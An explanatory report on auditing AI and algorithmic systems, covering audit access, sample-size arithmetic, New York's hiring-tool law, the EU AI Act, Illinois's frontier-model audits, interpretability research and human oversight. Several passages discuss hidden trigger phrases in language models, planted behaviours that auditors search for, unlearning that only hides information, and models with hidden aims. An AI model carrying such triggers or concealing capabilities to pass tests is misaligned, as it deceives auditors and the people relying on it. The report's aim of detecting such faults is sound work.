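Researchers found the cases that Epic's first sepsis model missed by comparing its outputs with patients' records. Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in other health software the same way, but could explain it only because they knew that the software predicted costs. Neither the comparison nor knowing what the software predicted would have revealed UnitedHealthcare's alleged rule that staff keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. To find that rule, an auditor would have had to read the managers' documents.

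### The argument for more than output access

As far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading AI models had seen little more than the models' outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough.

A language model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of them, and they may miss one that triggers a fault, such as the hidden phrase in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Auditors with access to the model's internals can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, and use this to guide their search.

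Output tests can also mislead. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors who see only outputs can't test the parts of a system separately, so they may not notice that a filter is blocking harmful answers the model would still give.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who knows that an unrepresentative group of people labeled the data, for example, can guess which biases to test for. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

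Developers have two main reasons to limit auditors' access. They fear that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself, which criminals could then misuse. An audit could also expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage the developer's reputation or lead to lawsuits.

Casper and colleagues think developers can manage the risk of leaks. Auditors could run their tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model, or work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly recruit them. But safeguards against leaks don't address a developer's fear of what an audit would find, so the law would probably have to require access.

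*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends output access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works on any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and shows how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues also consider output tests useful, so the two positions are compatible and differ mainly in emphasis. Some of the researchers on their 2024 paper worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models and would benefit from more access.

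How much access an auditor needs depends on the system. For a hospital score with thousands of past cases, comparing outputs with patients' outcomes may be enough to establish how often it is wrong. Deeper access is more valuable for language models, and for faults too rare or well hidden to appear in ordinary cases. Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it reassures regulators, so they want every audit to state what access the auditors had.

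### How many cases to check

If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no errors is

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If a system's error rate is 1%, an audit of 300 cases has about a 5% chance of finding no errors. An auditor who finds none in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free cases needed for this confidence is 3 divided by the rate to be ruled out, so showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

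This test is hard to pass. A system with an error rate of 0.5% would produce at least one error in 300 cases about 78% of the time, and after a single error, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6%. An auditor who wants good systems to pass reliably needs a larger sample.

A low overall error rate can hide a high one in a small group. If a group makes up 5% of cases, a random sample needs about 6,000 cases to include 300 from that group. The auditor could instead draw 300 cases from the group directly, but only if the records show who belongs to it.

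Comparing two groups takes more cases again. The number needed in each group is roughly

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). Telling a 4% error rate from a 2% one takes about 1,140 cases per group. Telling 3% from 2% takes about 3,800.

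The table assumes that checking a case takes half an hour.

| What the auditor wants to establish | Cases to check | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| The overall error rate is below 1% | 300 | 150 |
| The same for a group that makes up 5% of cases, from a random sample | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| The same for that group, drawing its cases directly | 300 | 150 |
| One group's error rate is 4% and another's is 2% | 2,280 | 1,140 |

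Measuring the catch rate, the share of the software's errors that human reviewers catch, is harder because the auditor needs a large enough sample of errors. An estimate accurate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 errors. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, a random sample would need about 10,000 cases to include that many. More accurate software requires an even larger sample, unless the auditor plants errors among the cases reviewers check.

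### When nobody knows the right answer

These samples are affordable where someone can look up or work out the right answer. A caseworker with a claimant's payslips and the benefit rules can calculate what the agency owed. At an assumed €50 an hour, checking 300 cases for half an hour each would cost €7,500.

An auditor checking denied hospital stays would have to rely on clinicians, who also make mistakes. If they wrongly faulted 2% of correct decisions, 300 correct decisions would produce about six apparent errors. A bigger sample would not help, because the number of false errors would grow in proportion. To confirm an error rate below 1%, the auditor would need a more reliable way of judging cases, such as having several clinicians review each one.

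Nobody learns how a rejected job applicant would have performed or what a detained person would have done if released. Because auditors can't check such decisions against outcomes, they tend to measure something they can count, such as the share of each group that the software selects.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 takes this approach. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to screen applicants have had to commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

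**impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group**

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. With only 100 people in each group, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

The ratio does not measure whether the software chose suitable people. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group, given enough applicants. The law also sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

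For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

The missing audits do not prove that employers broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other factors. Employers decide for themselves whether their use meets this test. Two companies could use the same software, yet only one would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been mistaken, as many of the British employers in the ICO's study probably were about their own tools.

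Employers may also have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market fall short and that some clients had paid for audits and not published them. Wright and colleagues calculate that breaking the law would cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more. An employer with a bad audit may therefore be better off not publishing it.

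### What the published audits leave out

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier finding less than it seems to, because the reports that Wright and colleagues studied contained about 30 ratios each. Even if only 2% of ratios are low, many reports will include one.

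Most audits lacked some applicants' race or sex. Suppose 40 of 100 women and half of the men advanced, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could range from 27% (40 of 150), if none of the 50 advanced, to 60% (90 of 150), if all did. The women's impact ratio could then range from 0.53 to 1. At a 60% selection rate, the men's ratio would be 0.83 because women would be the most selected group.

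Using similar extreme assumptions, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others. These figures show that a published ratio above 0.8 is often weak evidence of equal treatment, but they don't measure how many tools actually fell short.

Some audits had little to do with the employer's own hiring. The law lets an employer rely on data pooled from other companies that use the same tool, even if those companies require a different score to advance applicants. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of data from real hiring. In some cases, auditors had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would give similar results for every group no matter how the real tool behaved.

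Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that 20% of ratios were missing for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. The rule lets auditors avoid publishing figures based on a handful of people, but nobody then checks how the software treats these groups. Combining several years of data would help if the tool had not changed.

### How the city enforced the law

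The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not consulted the city's technology office.

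The department waited for complaints instead of looking for violations, but complaints often failed to reach it. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, operators misdirected 75% of their calls. Few people were likely to complain anyway, because an applicant who never receives a notice may not know that software was involved. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

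The law has had some effect. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. But so many audits were missing that the researchers could not tell whether discrimination had risen or fallen.

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act covers far more uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and safety components of products among the uses classed as high-risk. The duties for these systems, which include human oversight under Article 14, are not yet in force. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Its stated reasons are late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

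Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool indefinitely without its developer having to meet the new requirements.

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, other than biometric identification, no outsider has to assess the system before it goes on sale. *Article 43*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out a procedure in which the provider checks its own quality-management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act. This resembles an audit of documents and process, except that the provider conducts it.

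The provider also has no numerical standard of fairness to meet. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act tells developers to avoid unfair bias without saying how to measure it. Regulators can still investigate later. The 2026 regulation lets authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain documentation through the market regulator, which can demand it from the provider or from the organisation using the system. New York's department cannot demand evidence on its own initiative.

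Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that compliance will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. By the earlier calculation, the same money would pay for hand checks of roughly 950 to 1,600 benefit decisions. Neither replaces the other, because good documentation can prevent faults and a hand check only finds them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and says the July changes only bought time.

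### Illinois and the audit of AI developers

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the companies that build the most powerful AI models. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. From 2028, they must hire an auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law and follow the safety framework it requires them to write and publish.

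These auditors will have better access than those in New York. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says developers must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish, but may set security rules. The developer pays the auditor. The bill barred any other financial interest between them and any fee that depends on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it.

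Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, those fines equal 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so people harmed by a violation cannot sue under it.

An audit of this kind does not examine how a hospital or benefits agency uses the model. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar distinction in EU law between the dangers of a particular use, such as judging job applicants, and those that come from a model's general abilities. A developer could follow its safety framework perfectly while a customer set the wrong alarm threshold or gave an agent permission to delete data. Epic's second sepsis model needed very different thresholds at different health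 systems, which only an audit at each one would reveal.

### Which audits are worth the money

Cost is the smallest obstacle to auditing where people can work out the right answer. Access is harder to get, but output records are often enough to measure errors, and an agency or hospital already has its own records. The laws passed so far are weakest on auditors' independence and the duty to act on findings.

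| | Access | Independence | What happens after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Usually no direct access to the vendor's data or model | The employer chooses and pays the auditor | Local Law 144 does not require the employer to change or stop using the tool |
| EU, most listed high-risk uses | Full, because the developer checks its own system | None | The developer must bring the system into line with the Act, once the duties apply |
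| Illinois | All materials reasonably necessary | The developer pays, but not according to the result | The attorney general can seek fines if the developer has broken the law |

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has an incentive to report favorable results. Wright and colleagues cite research on air pollution that found false data from both companies and their outside auditors. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the auditor and charging the company a fixed fee.

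An organisation could also agree in advance which audit result will make it suspend its software. Suppose the invented benefits agency, whose software has a 4% error rate because of a data fault, has an independent auditor check 300 random outputs every three months. The agency must suspend the software if seven or more are wrong. Each check would have about a 96% chance of leading to suspension, but only about a 3% chance if the error rate were 1%. If the agency suspended the software after the first check, at three months, 900 wrong decisions would have taken effect, compared with 7,200 over two years. The four checks would take about 600 hours a year.

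## What interpretability can and cannot reveal

Interpretability has exposed dangerous faults that ordinary tests missed, most clearly in models simple enough to read. Researchers can also detect a good deal inside large language models, but have so far corrected only a minority of the errors they found there. Explanations shown to users mostly fail to help them catch errors, so interpretability is likely to benefit developers and auditors rather than users.

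### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records, a neural network scored 0.86 for accuracy (0.5 is guessing), while logistic regression, a simpler model, scored 0.77.

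The team decided against the networks because of what it found in a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors considered asthma a serious risk, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have denied these patients the care that had kept them alive.

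Testing on held-out records would not have exposed the problem, because those records contained the same pattern. The neural networks had presumably learned it too. The team knew how to correct the networks for asthma but could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant patients, for example, might also have received extra care that made their risk look low.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up a separate contribution from each input, plus a few from pairs of inputs:

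**risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …**

**probability of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−risk score))**

Each f is a graph that a doctor can inspect. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% chance of death. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, raising the chance to about 14%, and very low blood pressure can add another point, raising it to about 30%.

The graphs showed the asthma problem again, along with similar dips for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain that the original project had missed. They also showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal rates as zero. An expert can repair such a model by deleting or redrawing one graph. The model scored 0.857, slightly better than the opaque methods it was compared with.

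Even a readable model can be too large to present in full. When Caruana and colleagues used the method to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the model had more than 4,000 terms. They showed only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. Someone also has to know what the model is for. In a 2022 talk, Caruana said the original pneumonia model was a good one for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under current care, but needed repair before doctors used it to choose treatment.

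### The case for using only readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one would do as well, and that explaining an opaque model afterwards is a poor substitute. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Heat maps show which parts of an image a model used, but not how it used them. In one of Rudin's examples, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look almost identical.

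Rudin's main example is COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. On data from one Florida county, COMPAS was about as accurate as a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
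- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

A computer found these rules by searching for the list with the lowest value of

**share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules**

where λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. COMPAS is also opaque only because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that its documentation describes a model people could read if the company published it.

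Rudin proposes two possible laws. The stricter one would ban an opaque model wherever a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version that would require the organisation to show that no readable model has similar accuracy.

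### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on data that come as a table of meaningful measurements, such as age, blood pressure or number of arrests. When many different models fit such data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. In the hospital-return study, for example, the readable model scored 0.7833 and the best opaque one 0.7835. Three of the complex civil-war models that Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed lost their whole advantage over simpler models once the leakage was removed.

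Readable models are sometimes less accurate than black boxes. In the first pneumonia study, the black-box model scored 0.86 and the readable one 0.77, though better readable methods have appeared since. eCARTv5 also scored higher than the paper-based NEWS, but that comparison is not a fair test, because experts designed NEWS by hand rather than training it on the same data. Rudin's stricter law would not require anyone to give up accuracy, since it applies only where performance is equal. A law covering "similar" performance would need to specify how large a gap it allowed, because a readable model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 1,000 more mistakes in 100,000 decisions.

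Rudin concedes that readable models take more computing, more expert time and skills that many organisations lack. The extra resources seem justified for a bail or benefits tool that will be used to assess thousands of people. But anyone could understand the rule behind Robodebt, so readability would not have prevented it.

Images are harder, because a pixel means nothing on its own. Rudin describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of it, such as the head or throat, with examples from the training images. The comparisons determine the answer, so they accurately show how the network reached it. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were based on. But a doctor could still be unsure why the network rated two patches of an X-ray as similar.

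For text, the evidence is weaker. Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model, to route its calculations through 33,732 named medical concepts. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model of similar size, at picking out urgent cases from descriptions of patients and their messages. Steerling caught 35% of the hazards and Qwen 45%, and Steerling also raised more false alarms. Changing the concepts most closely linked to the hazard did no more to improve Steerling's answers than changing random ones. Its concepts were readable, but its answers seem to have depended mostly on other parts of the model. This is one model on one task, so it doesn't show that readable language models are impossible.

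### How researchers examine a large model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them at each layer to produce the next word. Researchers can record every activation, but the numbers have no labels.

1. **Finding features.** A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a medical emergency. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a case is an emergency. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites the activations as a much longer list in which only a few entries should be active at a time, and then work out what each entry stands for.
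2. **Tracing effects.** They follow a feature through later layers to see what it influences, for example by copying activations from one case into another.
3. **Intervening.** They strengthen, weaken or switch off the feature and check whether the output changes as expected. Without this step, the feature might merely accompany the behaviour without causing it.

Each step of an interpretability analysis can produce convincing but meaningless results. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, using the standard analysis of the time, found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotional scenes. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can also give plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. An auditor who receives an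 interpretability report should therefore ask whether the same method also detected the feature in an untrained network, and whether changing a random feature had the same effect as changing the reported one.

### Hazards that a probe finds and the output omits

Basu and colleagues tested whether finding a feature helps correct errors. They used 400 cases, of which doctors had judged 144 hazardous. A probe of Qwen's activations distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with 98.2% accuracy, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. In its written answers, Qwen identified only 45% of the hazards. The study's widely cited 53-point gap is the difference between these two figures.

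The gap subtracts one kind of measure from another, but this matters little because, if the probe's scores follow bell curves, it would catch about 97% of hazards at Qwen's false alarm rate. A more serious problem is that the researchers counted a hazard as identified only if the answer contained certain keywords. With a better method of reading the answers, Qwen's figure rose to 73%, which cuts the gap to about 25 points.

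The cases also came from two sources. A doctor wrote half of them, and 66% of those were hazardous. The other half were real patient messages, and 6% of those were hazardous. A probe that recognised only a case's source would score about 83%. The actual probe must have detected more than the source, but some of its success could come from a shortcut like those in the chest X-ray models.

The researchers then tried to correct Qwen by changing its activations.

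| Method | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Correct detections lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the sparse autoencoder's hazard features | 0 | 0 |
| Adding the typical difference between caught and missed hazards, at layer 22 | 16 | 5 |
| Adding a similar difference at layer 23, at greater strength | 19 | 4 |

The best result would raise detection from 45% to 56%. Basu and colleagues did not manage to test a random change of the same strength for comparison, and the counts don't show whether more harmless cases became false alarms. The autoencoder's failure may be weak evidence about the method in general, because the researchers trained it on only these 400 cases.

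Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends a case to a person when it detects a hazard the written answer omits. An organisation may then not need to correct the model internally. The alarm could help catch more hazards even if nobody understood the rest of the model. The hospital would first have to test the alarm on its own messages, because the study's real messages contained only 12 hazards.

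Sparse autoencoders also did badly in *AxBench* (2025), a broader test of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour on purpose. Instructing the model in its prompt or training it further worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), where they used labelled examples to choose and name the features and came close to the results of further training. But developers with labelled examples could also train the model on them directly, so the autoencoder has to offer something else, such as a clearer view of what changed.

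### Whether single neurons are readable after all

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because a network's basic units, its neurons, seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reporting that researchers can describe a model's workings as compactly with neurons as with autoencoder features.

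In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have a single main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things turn out to respond to related ones. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this view a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on the threshold below which researchers ignore weak activations.

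Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea on another model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92% of activations among most of the model's neurons, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons, written by AI agents, predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) compared 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. Even if a person can interpret each neuron, the full set behind one answer may be too large to interpret.

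Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. For example, one neuron promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but rarely for both at once.

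The second part, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), is more relevant to auditors. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. By comparing the neurons of an altered model with those of the original, auditors could find behaviours that the researchers had hidden, but they would need access to both models.

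These studies show that people can describe many of a model's parts and sometimes use them to find a planted fault, but none followed a decision about a patient, claimant or defendant. To show that interpretability tools help in practice, researchers would have to give some auditors the tools and others only the model's outputs, then count the real faults each group found. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to the leading companies' unpublished models.

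### Approving a use instead of understanding a model

Konrad and colleagues use the term "open-box fallacy" for the belief that nobody should deploy an AI system until someone can explain its internals. They point out that hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons think, relying instead on exams, supervised practice, records of results, liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues want similar arrangements, with six properties, for each use of an AI system, and they rated how far American rules for three fields provide those properties.

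| Property | What has to be in place | Medical AI | Hiring software | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited to a domain | A stated use, and evidence that real use stays within it | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Independently checkable | A way for outsiders to check the outputs | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Monitored | A plan for detecting failures after release | Weak | Partial | Weak |
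| Accountable | A named party responsible for this use | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Contestable | Reasons and an appeal for the people affected | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Revocable | Triggers, set in advance, for restricting or stopping use | Partial | Weak | Weak |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. For approval, each property counts as 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if not, and the lowest value decides:

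**approval score = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)**

A single 0 blocks the system regardless of its other scores, because an average would let a very accurate benefits system make up for having no appeals. A score of 1 allows the responsible institution to consider the system but does not oblige it to approve.

In one review that Konrad and colleagues cite, only 62 of 692 AI medical devices had documents that included a planned post-release study. The rule would block most of the others, including any that save lives, until their makers added proper monitoring. This is more a reason to give existing devices time to comply than to drop the requirement, because the rule makes clear what a device lacks and monitoring is usually possible.

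Under yes-or-no scoring, a system can also get credit for a safeguard that exists mainly on paper, such as the appeals process for South Africa's grant, which accepts no new evidence. Konrad and colleagues would require records of appeal outcomes, but these would help only if the assessor asked why so many appeals failed.

The comparison with surgeons is also imperfect because one surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients, while a fault in shared software can simultaneously affect every hospital that uses it. Software therefore needs stricter checks before release than a surgeon needs before practicing, whether or not those checks examine its internals.

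### Faults that are hard to see from outside

Faults that output checks may never reveal are the strongest challenge to the open-box argument. The asthma rule is only partly an example, because an auditor could have found it without reading the model. Entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, would have shown a lower predicted risk with asthma. With 46 inputs, the auditor could test each one this way, although testing combinations would take longer. Nobody can test every sentence someone might type into a language model.

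A hidden trigger phrase, like those in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, is a clearer case, because monitoring and appeals may find nothing before the first failure either. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" dangerous information seemed to hide the information rather than remove it. Such a model could pass a test of its outputs even though someone with the right technique could still recover the information.

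Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that developers can't fully set limits on a model's behaviour while they don't understand how it works, and that better interpretability would help. This matters most where a few mistakes could be very harmful.

Konrad and colleagues accept that examining internals may be the most direct way to detect a model that pursues hidden aims, but they argue that detecting such a model doesn't make it controllable, and cite the 53-point gap. However, an organisation that finds a hidden trigger can refuse to use the model instead of repairing its internals. The poor results of steering therefore do little to weaken the case for examining internals.

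An inspection that finds no faults is much weaker evidence than one that finds a fault. Shone and Dunlap's auditors were looking for behaviours researchers had planted, and nobody knows how many natural faults the same tools would miss. A clean inspection also wouldn't show that a hospital had set the right alarm threshold or that a claimant could appeal. For a benefits tool with a few dozen inputs, whose errors the agency can correct by repaying people, the six properties and a readable model would cover most of the risk. For an agent that acts on free text and can do irreversible damage, an internal inspection is worth adding, but limits on the agent's permissions would still protect people from a fault the inspection missed.

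## What makes human oversight work

A human reviewer does little good without the time, information and authority to stop a system's wrong outputs, and a reason to look for them. The successful design with the strongest evidence comes from Swedish breast screening, where software determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram but never cleared a woman on its own.

### What an overseer needs

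*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers reduce risk only if they meet four conditions.

| Condition | What it means | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The overseer can change the output or its effects | The stop button doesn't work, or managers ignore objections by default |
| Knowledge | The overseer can recognise a risk and knows what to do about it | A warning leaves only a few seconds to understand the situation |
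| Attention | The overseer can stay focused and follow through on a decision | Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that the mind wanders |
| Motive | The overseer wants to reduce the risk | A recruiter who must correct unfair rejections is also under orders to invite only the top candidates |

Human oversight needs all four conditions, so better explanations can't make up for a lack of authority. Some measures help one condition and harm another. If staff have to write a report whenever they override the software, they may check more carefully, but they may also let a suspicious output through because they can't justify their doubts.

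Power seems to affect how responsible people feel. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw less connection between their actions and a drone crash.

Some faults are invisible to anyone who reviews one case at a time, as they were to the doctors using the biased health software. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend oversight at several levels. In a hospital, a radiologist would correct individual reports, a developer would watch for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer could order retraining. But adding overseers does not automatically make a system safer. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

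### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act will make oversight compulsory for high-risk systems once its postponed duties apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to the task must be able to

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions,
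- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output, and
- bring the system to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

For systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this double check disproportionate can waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. Those are also settings where a false match could lead to someone being detained.

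Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers overseers' knowledge and power in some detail. It addresses their attention only through a provision on awareness of automation bias, and it does not mention their motive. The trial of physicians trained in AI suggested that awareness is a weak remedy for this bias.

The article also sets no minimum time per case or minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to such a requirement. An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button works, but not that anyone would press it in time.

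### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and concluded that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green argues that most research suggests people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Because the policies assume they can, a government may adopt a system it should have rejected, then blame its staff when something goes wrong.

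In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If scores do change sentences, the court should have examined whether COMPAS was good enough.

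In Green's example of shifted blame, Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the people using it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. But the department's leaders had chosen the system, which by the chief's account was wrong 96% of the time. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a similar outcome after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show.

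People can probably oversee algorithms in some cases. Green mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. The intensive-care doctors in the simulation stopped most unsafe doses. Sterz and colleagues read "effectively" in Article 14 as setting a minimum standard. On that reading, an organisation whose reviewers approve everything is breaking the rule, but this protects people only if regulators can detect it.

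Htin would address the problem of blame by treating an organisation as negligent if it puts someone in charge of a system without both designing the job around human abilities and training that person for the system's failures.

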